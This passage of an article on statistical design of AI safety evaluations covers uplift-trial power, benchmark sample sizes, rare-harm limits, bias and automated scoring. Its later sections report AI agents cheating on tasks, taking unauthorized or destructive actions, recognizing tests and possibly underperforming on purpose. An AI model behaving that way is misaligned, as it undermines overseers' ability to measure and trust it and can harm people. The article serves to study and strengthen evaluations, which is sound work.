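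The argument relies on the premise that uplift studies do not currently feed into a "go/no-go" decision, but this is not true for a developer whose policy ties safeguards to a capability threshold. A descriptive study can show such a developer how a model helps, but not that it helps too little to matter. Variation between people is also a reason for larger groups, since it adds to the random error.

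The paper's rule of thumb for sample size has a similar weakness. The rule is to divide 1 by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the rule gives 100 people, which is meant to be enough to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

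Romero-Severson and colleagues also want a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Whether this conflicts with the lesson about low baselines depends on the success rate the planner counts as dangerous. If 1% succeed without AI and the dangerous level is 20%, about 32 people per group give 80% power, but a dangerous level of 2% would require well over a thousand.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), presented at a workshop on AI governance, takes nearly the opposite position. Its 33 guidelines treat low power as a threat to a study's conclusions, and it sets α at 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. It also recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of relying on a yes-or-no test.

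The advice on intervals suits safety decisions well, but the stricter α leads to more false clearances in rule-in evaluations, which most uplift trials are. A two-sided test at the 0.005 level would need about 540 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power. At the Active Site trial's actual size, the power would be only about 7%, so a developer that treated every non-significant result as reassuring would release about 93% of the models that double the success rate. In a rule-out evaluation, the same α would protect strongly against false clearances.

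### A larger study with only two verdicts

A trial with many participants can still have small groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers divided participants among the four fields, then into three groups within each field, so most groups had about 45 people. One group worked without the AI model, another used it from the start, and the third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model.

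Under the framework, uplift is material only if the gain is statistically significant, is at least 10% of the grading scale, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon then added training and content filters aimed at that weakness, and material uplift no longer appeared in a follow-up test with the same criteria.

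Setting the size of a material gain in advance is good practice, but the double requirement makes the test lenient. As with the dual-criterion drug trials, a model whose true benefit is exactly 10% of the scale will fall short of that mark about half the time, however many people take part. Here it must reach the mark in two comparisons. The study also corrects for testing many measures. Suppose individual grades have a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, and the study tests 20 measures. In the comparison of plans written from scratch, the correction would cut the chance of detecting a true gain of 10% as significant on any one measure from about 78% to 39%. If a model helps with many measures, the study has several chances to detect the benefit, which partly offsets the leniency.

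Each field receives one of two verdicts, so it would be labeled "no material uplift" whether the model clearly did not help or the data were too noisy to tell. A third verdict, "gray zone", would separate these cases using the same data. If the upper end of the confidence interval for a gain is below 10% of the scale, the study has ruled out material uplift on that measure. If the interval extends above 10% but the result fails the test, the verdict would be "gray zone".

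Researchers can show this distinction even if they planned only one threshold. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a randomized study of whether talking to AI models shifts people's values, reports beside every null result the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting. For the Active Site trial, that would be a rise from 6.6% to about 20%, roughly a tripling. The largest uplift that the data do not exclude, 2.62 times, is more informative because it also reflects the trial's results.

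## Sizing an automated benchmark

Automated benchmarks tend to be short of test items, whereas uplift trials are short of participants. A team can usually run the same item on a model hundreds of times at little cost, but an expert has to write and check every new item. The planner therefore chooses both the number of items and the number of runs per item, and extra runs cannot fully make up for having too few items.

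Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A better score doesn't establish that the improvement carries over to other situations, and testing that takes many different items.

### Variance between items and between runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. A model's score on item i then has two parts:

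s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that item over endless runs, and ε_i is the luck of a single run. Some items are harder than others, so x_i varies from item to item. That is the item variance, Var(x). The run variance, E[σ²], is the variance of ε_i averaged over the items. If a team runs each of n items k times, the variance of the model's average score is

[Var(x) + E[σ²]/k] / n

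More items shrink both terms, but more runs per item shrink only the second.

Miller gives the example of a benchmark scored right or wrong, with items spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The item variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Running every item twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

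A team can sometimes remove the run variance without repeats. If a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first word, the team can use the probability the model assigned to the right answer as the score. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering.

Miller advises against another shortcut, lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. On a true-or-false test, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time at the normal setting will give it every time at temperature zero, and one that gives it 40% of the time will never give it. In Miller's example, this triples the item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from a single run is no more precise than before, and repeating the run no longer improves precision.

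### The effective sample size

Let ρ be the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from differences between items:

ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²])

If ρ is 0, every run is as informative as a run on a new item. If ρ is 1, the model always gets the same result on the same item, so a second run adds nothing. The design effect is the factor by which repeated runs inflate the variance, compared with the same number of independent runs:

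design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. This never exceeds n/ρ, however large k is. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so a benchmark with 100 items is equivalent to at most 300 independent runs.

| Runs per item | Total runs on 100 items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
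| 4 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 294 |

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of runs per item, k, is about √[(cost of an item / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. This is a standard result from survey sampling. If a new item costs 100 times as much as a run, the formula gives 14 runs per item when ρ is 1/3 but only 3 when ρ is 0.9. A team can estimate ρ with a pilot that runs a few dozen items several times each.

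The formulas for three-outcome designs work if the planner replaces the number of patients with the effective sample size. Suppose a 60% success rate on hacking tasks is acceptable and 70% is dangerous. Under Shan's limits, which allow at most a 15% chance of a wrong firm verdict and require at least a 75% chance of a correct one, the evaluation needs 67 independent attempts. If ρ is 1/3 and the team runs each task five times, the design effect is 2.33 and the team needs 32 tasks. A two-outcome design with 15% error rates needs 46 tasks. The three-outcome design therefore saves 14 expert-written tasks, but as with drug trials, the benefit depends on someone making good decisions about the inconclusive results.

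Items can also overlap. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask many questions about the same passage, and multilingual ones translate the same question into many languages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three such benchmarks, with and without accounting for this overlap. The effective sample sizes below come from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Separate passages or source questions | Design effect | Effective sample size |
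|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (translated math) | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise result. A set of hacking tasks built on the same few pieces of vulnerable software could also give a less precise result than its number of tasks suggests.

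### These items, or items like them

The item variance matters only if the evaluators want to generalize beyond the benchmark's items. AI 800-3, a document from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary of the document, defines the first as performance on the items in the benchmark and the second as performance across the wider universe of similar items.

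Benchmark accuracy treats the items as fixed, so Var(x) drops out and only the run variance remains. The team can therefore make the estimate as precise as it likes by adding runs. With 100 items, Miller's variances and ten runs per item, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the score for benchmark accuracy and 6.2 points for generalized accuracy. With 1,000 runs per item, the margin falls to 0.25 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 5.7 for generalized accuracy.

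NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could truthfully report, with a tiny margin of error, that a new model is better on a particular safety test and still have little evidence that it would be better on other tests of the same kind. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether an update changed a model's behavior on a fixed checklist. A decision about a capability threshold needs generalized accuracy, because the threshold concerns what attackers could do with the model, and the attackers' targets will not be in the benchmark.

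NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each item's difficulty and each AI model's underlying ability. In tests with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It relies on more assumptions, though it offers ways to check some of them, and it separates item variance from run variance. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models' performance varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. So ρ is higher for the table questions and repeat runs help less there, which the average scores alone don't show.

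### Separating two low cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%.

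That is a fivefold difference, but both rates are low. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent runs per model that would detect it with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.008 × 0.992 + 0.041 × 0.959) / 0.033² ≈ 340

An exact test would need closer to 400, because the better model would cheat only about three times in 340 runs.

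According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single instance of cheating. The number of runs is probably higher, because 125 equally weighted runs cannot average 4.1%. Five instances would be 4.0% and six would be 4.8%. Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as the interval from 140 independent runs. With 140 effective runs per model, the chance of detecting the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is only a little over 40%.

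Gray Swan could run the scenarios more often, but whether that would be enough depends on ρ. A cheating rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats once in 25 runs on every scenario, or that it cheats every time on one scenario out of 25 and never on the others. In the first case ρ is 0, and each run counts as a separate observation. In the second case ρ is 1, and repeating the scenarios adds no information because the result is still one bad scenario out of 25.

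| ρ | Largest effective sample from 25 scenarios | Runs per scenario to reach 340 | Scenarios needed with 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 14 | 68 |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 19 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 41 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 250 | Impossible | 96 |
| 0.3 | 83 | Impossible | 150 |

Once ρ exceeds about 0.07, 25 scenarios are too few, no matter how many times the team runs each one. For example, if Gray Swan made 250 runs per model and its interval allows for the choice of scenarios, an effective sample of 140 implies a ρ of about 0.09. Adding scenarios makes the effective sample large enough in every row of the table.

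Pairing reduces these numbers. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the team can calculate the difference between them within each scenario and average the differences. If a scenario that tempts one model also tempts the other, the subtraction removes that shared variation. Miller calls this a free gain in precision and gives the example of two models whose item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. (The paper puts the reduction in variance at a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

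Pairing helps less here because GPT-6.2 Astra almost never cheats, so its results provide little information about which scenarios are tempting. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' true cheating rates, pairing removes about 37% of the item variance. If ρ is 0.05, the team needs 23 runs per scenario instead of 41. If ρ is 0.1, the comparison becomes possible with 83 runs per scenario. If ρ is 0.3, no number of runs is enough with these 25 scenarios.

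If the claim is only that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less on these particular 25 scenarios, none of this applies, and 14 runs of each scenario are enough whatever ρ is. The difference between the two ends of the ranking is also secure. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and about ten independent runs per model could distinguish that from the 0.8% at the other end. Even if repeated runs added no information, the 25 scenarios would provide more than ten.

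### A verdict from a confidence interval

Many evaluators compare a score with a fixed bar instead of another model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a three-outcome rule for this, intended for software teams that test AI agents. The team runs the agent n times, calculates a 95% confidence interval for its pass rate, and compares the interval with the bar:

| Position of the interval | Verdict |
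|---|---|
| Entirely at or above the bar | Pass |
| Entirely below the bar | Fail |
| Bar inside the interval | Gray |

Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that is unrelated to Wilson and colleagues' pilot trials. In the paper's example, the required pass rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. Recalculating the intervals slightly changes some of the published numbers but none of the verdicts.

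| Runs | Passed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Gray |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Gray |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An agent with 180 successes in 200 runs barely passes. The lower limit is 85.06%, and 179 successes would give a gray verdict. An agent whose true pass rate is 90% will get at least 180 successes only about 56% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 363 runs. These runs have to be independent, so a team testing general ability with repeated items has to multiply that number by the design effect.

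With this interval, the rule is equivalent to a pair of ordinary tests. The agent passes if its observed rate is above the bar by at least

1.96 × √[bar × (1 − bar) / n]

and fails if it is below the bar by more than that. Both tests have the same null hypothesis, that the true rate is exactly at the bar, whereas Shan's two tests have different ones. An agent exactly at the bar therefore passes about 2.5% of the time, fails about 2.5% of the time and gets a gray verdict the other 95%. This is true at any sample size. Quadrupling the runs halves the distance the agent has to be from the bar, but it also halves the random error in the observed rate.

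As a result, no sample size guarantees a firm verdict on which side of 85% an agent is on. The planner has to add a margin by choosing a pass rate above 85% and sizing the benchmark so that an agent with that rate usually passes.

| True pass rate, with a bar at 85% | Independent runs for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 80 |
| 90% | about 360 |
| 87% | about 2,400 |
| 86% | about 9,800 |
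| 85% | Impossible |

An agent with a true rate of 80%, 5 points below the bar, also needs about 430 runs for an 80% chance of failing, so a planner with a margin of 5 points on both sides of the bar should plan for 430 runs.

That is far more than the roughly 40 runs a Shan design needs with 80% and 90% as its two hypotheses and the limits used earlier. Most of the extra runs are needed for the interval rule to reliably give borderline agents a gray verdict. Storer wanted this, but Shan's design does not do it. The interval rule also treats false clearances and false alarms alike. To make false clearances rarer than false alarms, a safety team could use a 99% interval for passing an agent and a 90% interval for failing it.

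Hundreds of runs can be expensive when each is a long task. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time a team changes its agent. (The paper's sample-size formula for a single agent would ask for nearly twice as many runs, because it includes a factor of two that belongs in comparisons between two groups.)

The paper's rule for combining scenarios increases the number of runs needed. A suite passes only if every scenario passes, and a single gray verdict makes the whole suite gray. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios, and the results are independent, it will pass all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts. For an 80% chance of passing the suite, it would need about a 99.6% chance of passing each scenario. With a true rate of 90% against a bar of 85%, that takes about 880 runs per scenario instead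 of 363. A team that mainly cares about the average across scenarios should set its bar for the average.

Bhardwaj has a separate rule for checking whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. A non-significant difference counts as a pass only if the test had enough power. The new version fails only if the decline is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. As with the dual-criterion drug trials, the rule therefore misses a true decline of exactly that minimum size about half the time or more, whatever the sample size. This contradicts a theorem in the paper, which states that the test has 90% power or whatever level the planner specifies.

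### A benchmark too small to pass almost anyone

In *AusClinBench* (2026), Daniel Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, applied the interval rule to 28 AI models. Epstein wrote 142 questions about the rules that doctors in Australia must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidizes and who should get which vaccine. Before running any model, Epstein decided that the main result would be whether the leading model's interval lay above a 90% bar, below it or across it. If it lay across the bar, more questions would be needed.

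The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of the 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. By then Epstein had raised the threshold to 95%, but the interval contains both the old threshold and the new one, so the verdict is gray under either.

| Bar | Fail | Gray | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 to 116 correct | 117 to 130 | 131 to 137 |
| 95% | 0 to 125 correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

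With the bar at 95%, a model can make only one mistake and still pass. A model that knows 98% of such rules would pass about 24% of the time, and one that knows 99% would pass only about 60%. Calculating this before the first run would have shown that the benchmark would seldom pass a good model, although it could fail a weak one.

Epstein estimates that if GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would put its whole interval below 95%. By the same method, about 475 would put the whole interval above 90%. So with enough questions, the same model would pass the original 90% bar and fail the new 95% bar. These numbers assume that the observed score stays at exactly 92.7%. If 92.7% is the true rate and the observed score can vary by chance, an 80% chance of a firm verdict requires about 790 questions for the 95% bar and 890 for the 90% bar.

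An estimate based on the observed score is also unstable, because the required number of questions depends on the square of the score's distance from the bar. The leader had 126 correct answers before Epstein corrected a single answer key, and that correction raised the estimate from about 205 questions to 350. Choosing a margin in advance is safer. For example, a benchmark with a 95% bar needs about 480 questions to give a model that correctly answers questions on 98% of the rules an 80% chance of passing, and one that does so on 92% an 80% chance of failing.

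Repeating the existing questions would hardly help. Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, and the two runs agreed on 276 of 284 results. If that model was right about 85% of the time, the correlation between repeated results on the same question, ρ, is roughly 0.9. Five runs of all 137 questions would then give about as much information as 149 independent questions, only 12 more than a single run. This estimate is rough and comes from one model at temperature zero, where Miller's warning about item variance applies.

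Testing more models on the same questions does not add much precision either. Pooled across all 28 models, accuracy was 56.0% on 671 answers about subsidized medicines and 79.3% on 560 answers about recognizing emergencies. But those answers came from only 24 questions on the first subject and 20 on the second. When Epstein allowed for this by resampling questions, the 95% interval for the difference was 34 points wide, from 6 to 40. It would have been about 10 points wide if all the answers were independent.

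Comparing many models makes it harder to tell any two of them apart. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored more than 10 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a single comparison that treats their answers as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.01. Yet Epstein could not separate any two of the five best models tested under the main setup. The 28 models make 378 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers the p-value needed for a pair like this one to about 0.0002. A developer that wants to know whether a new model is safer than its predecessor can avoid most of this correction by naming that comparison in advance. Testing the top-scoring model against a threshold raises the same concern, because the highest of 28 scores is more likely than the others to be high by luck.

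Epstein raised the bar on September 7, 2026, after seeing the results of an updated version of the benchmark. The stated clinical reason was that a model that gets one rule in ten wrong is not fit to advise on a subsidy or a vaccine. Epstein also disclosed that a "fail" verdict would mean continuing the project and that the higher bar made this verdict easier to reach. The change did not affect the outcome this time, but the error rates of the interval rule hold only if the bar is fixed before anyone sees the score. With an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, someone choosing the bar afterwards could pass the model by setting the bar at 87% or fail it by setting the bar at 97%.

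## Questions that no feasible sample size can settle

A few hundred more questions would probably have been enough for Epstein's clinical benchmark to produce a firm verdict. Adding questions helps much less when a harm is so rare that no feasible test is likely to show it. It also doesn't help when test results differ systematically from what would happen in real use, because a larger test then produces the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

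### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a share p of independent test prompts. Each response is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the probability of no harmful responses in n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team clears every model that gets a clean result, the false clearance rate for a model with harm rate p is its chance of getting a clean result. Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, calculates how many prompts are needed to keep this rate below 5%. The table's last column gives the rate for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

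| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Prompts needed | False clearance with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |

So 520 clean responses are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

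p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no mortality. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the exact upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the prompts share templates, the effective sample size is smaller and the limit is higher.

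Such limits are deliberately pessimistic, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can mislead when used in further calculations. For example, a model with 100 clean responses has an upper limit of about 3%. A developer comparing models by their limits would treat it as five times as dangerous as the model with 520 clean responses, although neither produced a harmful response in testing. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from what people already know about the risk. For a very rare harm, though, 520 clean responses would barely change the starting estimate.

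Requiring zero harmful responses also causes many false alarms. Suppose a 1% harm rate is dangerous and 0.5% is acceptable. With 299 prompts, an acceptable model gives at least one harmful response 78% of the time. To limit the chances of failing an acceptable model and clearing a dangerous one to 5% each, the team would need about 3,100 prompts and would have to clear models with up to 22 harmful responses. If both harm rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 310,000 prompts.

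### The rarest harm a benchmark can address

Kaur also does the calculation in reverse, starting from the largest benchmark a team can afford. Let p be the dangerous harm rate and rp the acceptable one. A clean result on N prompts multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by roughly e^(−Np(1 − r)). If the team's costs and prior odds require this factor to be τ or less, the lowest dangerous rate that the benchmark can address is

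p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur's main example has a budget of 100,000 prompts, an acceptable rate half the dangerous one, and a τ of 0.5. The boundary is then 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below it, even 100,000 clean responses would not halve the odds of danger. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, and a τ of 0.01 raises the boundary to about one in 11,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so its boundary at a τ of 0.01 is 0.44%.

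Harms that occur at rates below the boundary can still matter. A model that responds harmfully to one in 100,000 dangerous requests would do so about 100 times in ten million such requests. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur does not claim that such help is this rare. If a developer suspects that a harm's rate falls below the boundary, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean results cannot establish safety and to name the other evidence it is using.

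### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur shows that whether a single harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result depends on the harm rate. The table gives the factor by which each result multiplies the odds of danger, assuming 520 prompts and an acceptable rate that is half the dangerous rate.

| Dangerous harm rate | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
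| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If the dangerous rate is below about 0.13%, one harmful response changes the odds more than a clean result does. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence. The two results point in opposite directions only if the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%. Above that, both suggest that the model is safer. For example, a model with a 1% harm rate would average about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower.

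In this comparison, one harmful response can at most double the odds that the model is dangerous, because an acceptable model would produce half as many as a dangerous one. A single success is far stronger evidence if an acceptable model should never be able to produce it, as with the Astra hacking runs.

### Getting more information from each trial

For harms below the boundary, Kaur suggests raising the chance that each trial exposes a dangerous model. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure produces the harm with a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so with an acceptable one. If n independent trials all fail to produce it, they multiply the odds of danger by

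[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The earlier procedure, which succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, could be a campaign by a team of expert attackers. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would if the dangerous harm rate were 0.1%. But if the team succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that single one. The procedure therefore has to fail against most acceptable models as well as succeed against dangerous ones.

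To measure q₁, the team needs a model known to be capable, called a positive control. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The control also needs enough trials, because even if all ten campaigns against it succeed, the team can be 95% confident only that q₁ is above 74%. Measuring q₀ is harder because the team needs models it knows are acceptable, but a cautious upper estimate is enough.

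Campaigns also have to be independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

Expert attacks are good for finding out whether a model can do something, but they don't measure how often it misbehaves without provocation. For that question, the team could use a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline responses. This would give it more events and might raise the category above the boundary, but the team would then need evidence that borderline responses predict the serious ones.

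### Errors that stay the same size

Even a huge sample can be misleading if the result is biased, which means that it differs from the truth by some average amount b. A measured success rate is then the true rate plus b plus the average of n random errors. Squaring the total error and taking its expected value gives

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The random errors average out to zero, so no term combining them with the bias remains. More data reduces only the second term.

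Suppose a model would succeed in 50% of real attacks of some kind, but in only 45% under the conditions of its evaluation.

| Attempts | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |

After the first 100 attempts, bias accounts for most of the error. With 10,000 attempts, the evaluators would report a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 46%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

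### Conditions unlike real use

Test prompts may differ from the requests a model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of AI chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference isn't necessarily a flaw, since the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks and most users are not attackers. Checking whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks would require a large collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

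Without such a check, finding no harmful responses on a benchmark places no limit on the harm rate in use. A model might refuse every plainly worded request but comply with half of those written in code. If 10% of real attacks are written in code and the benchmark contains no coded requests, the model will show a 0% harm rate on the benchmark at any sample size while complying with 5% of real attacks.

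Another source of bias is weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a model can do. Evaluators usually limit the computation an agent may use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising these limits changed both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success rates on the seven benchmarks the institute tested rose by up to 25%. Newer models gained more than older ones from the extra computation. A fixed limit may therefore hide part of the improvement between model generations, and an older model may be a poor positive control for a newer one.

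Evaluators can check for this by raising the limit in steps. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit they can test, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts of automated tests and found refusals and faulty tool use, among other problems. If a broken tool spoils 10% of runs, a model that would otherwise succeed 70% of the time will score 63%. Cheating can bias scores upward, because a model may pass a task without the skill the task is meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

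### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

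A model's belief that it is being tested could bias a result in either direction. The model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it assumes that actions in a simulation are harmless. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform.

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that newer Claude models took fewer unauthorized actions in simulated cybersecurity tests than an earlier one. But the newer models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's suggestion that better training may have contributed. Running the same tests more times would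 measure the improvement more precisely but would not show what caused it.

The size of the bias is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused this whole difference, and arose in half of the test episodes but never in real use, the measured unsafe rate would be about 32%, while the rate in real use would be 39%. However, the comparison wasn't randomized, and a blatantly dangerous instruction might make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

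Other research suggests a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's stated awareness of a test had a limited effect on its behavior. But models don't always state that they have recognized a test, so comparing runs with and without such statements could miss part of the bias. Li and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which researchers alter the internal activity associated with test awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

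Test awareness also weakens the positive control. If the reference model reveals its capability in tests but the new model hides its own, q₁ will be too high and a failed attack will look more reassuring than it should. Repeated trials don't help if the new model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, because all the clean results then come from the same policy, and 100,000 of them may be no more informative than a few.

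Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated, because models have sometimes said this when they were dealing with real people. Test awareness is therefore a bigger problem for a rule-out evaluation, which relies on good behavior, than for a rule-in evaluation. It may sometimes prevent evaluators from reaching any verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

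### Mistakes in automatic scoring

Many evaluations use another AI model to decide which responses are harmful. Suppose that 0.1% of responses are truly harmful. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of harmful responses, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly passes 99% of harmless ones. The reported harm rate will be

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0109

or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Only one in twelve flagged responses is really harmful.

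A completely harmless model would score 1.0% with the same scorer. Telling it apart from the model that scores 1.1%, with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 80,000 responses. Even then, the team has to know the scorer's specificity almost exactly, because if it were 98.9% instead of 99%, the harmless model would also score 1.1%. A rule that requires zero flagged responses would be useless here, because the harmless model would meet it on 520 prompts only about 0.5% of the time.

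For rare harms, the simplest remedy is for people to check every flagged response. Out of 100,000 responses, the scorer would flag about 1,090. Removing the false alarms would leave 90 of the 100 harmful responses, for an estimate of 0.09%. The team could estimate how many harmful responses the scorer misses by testing it on responses already known to be harmful.

When the outcome is more common, a random sample of human labels can correct the score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the AI scorer's average over all responses and adds the average of the human score minus the AI score on the labeled ones. This replaces an unknown bias with random error, which the team can reduce by collecting more human labels.

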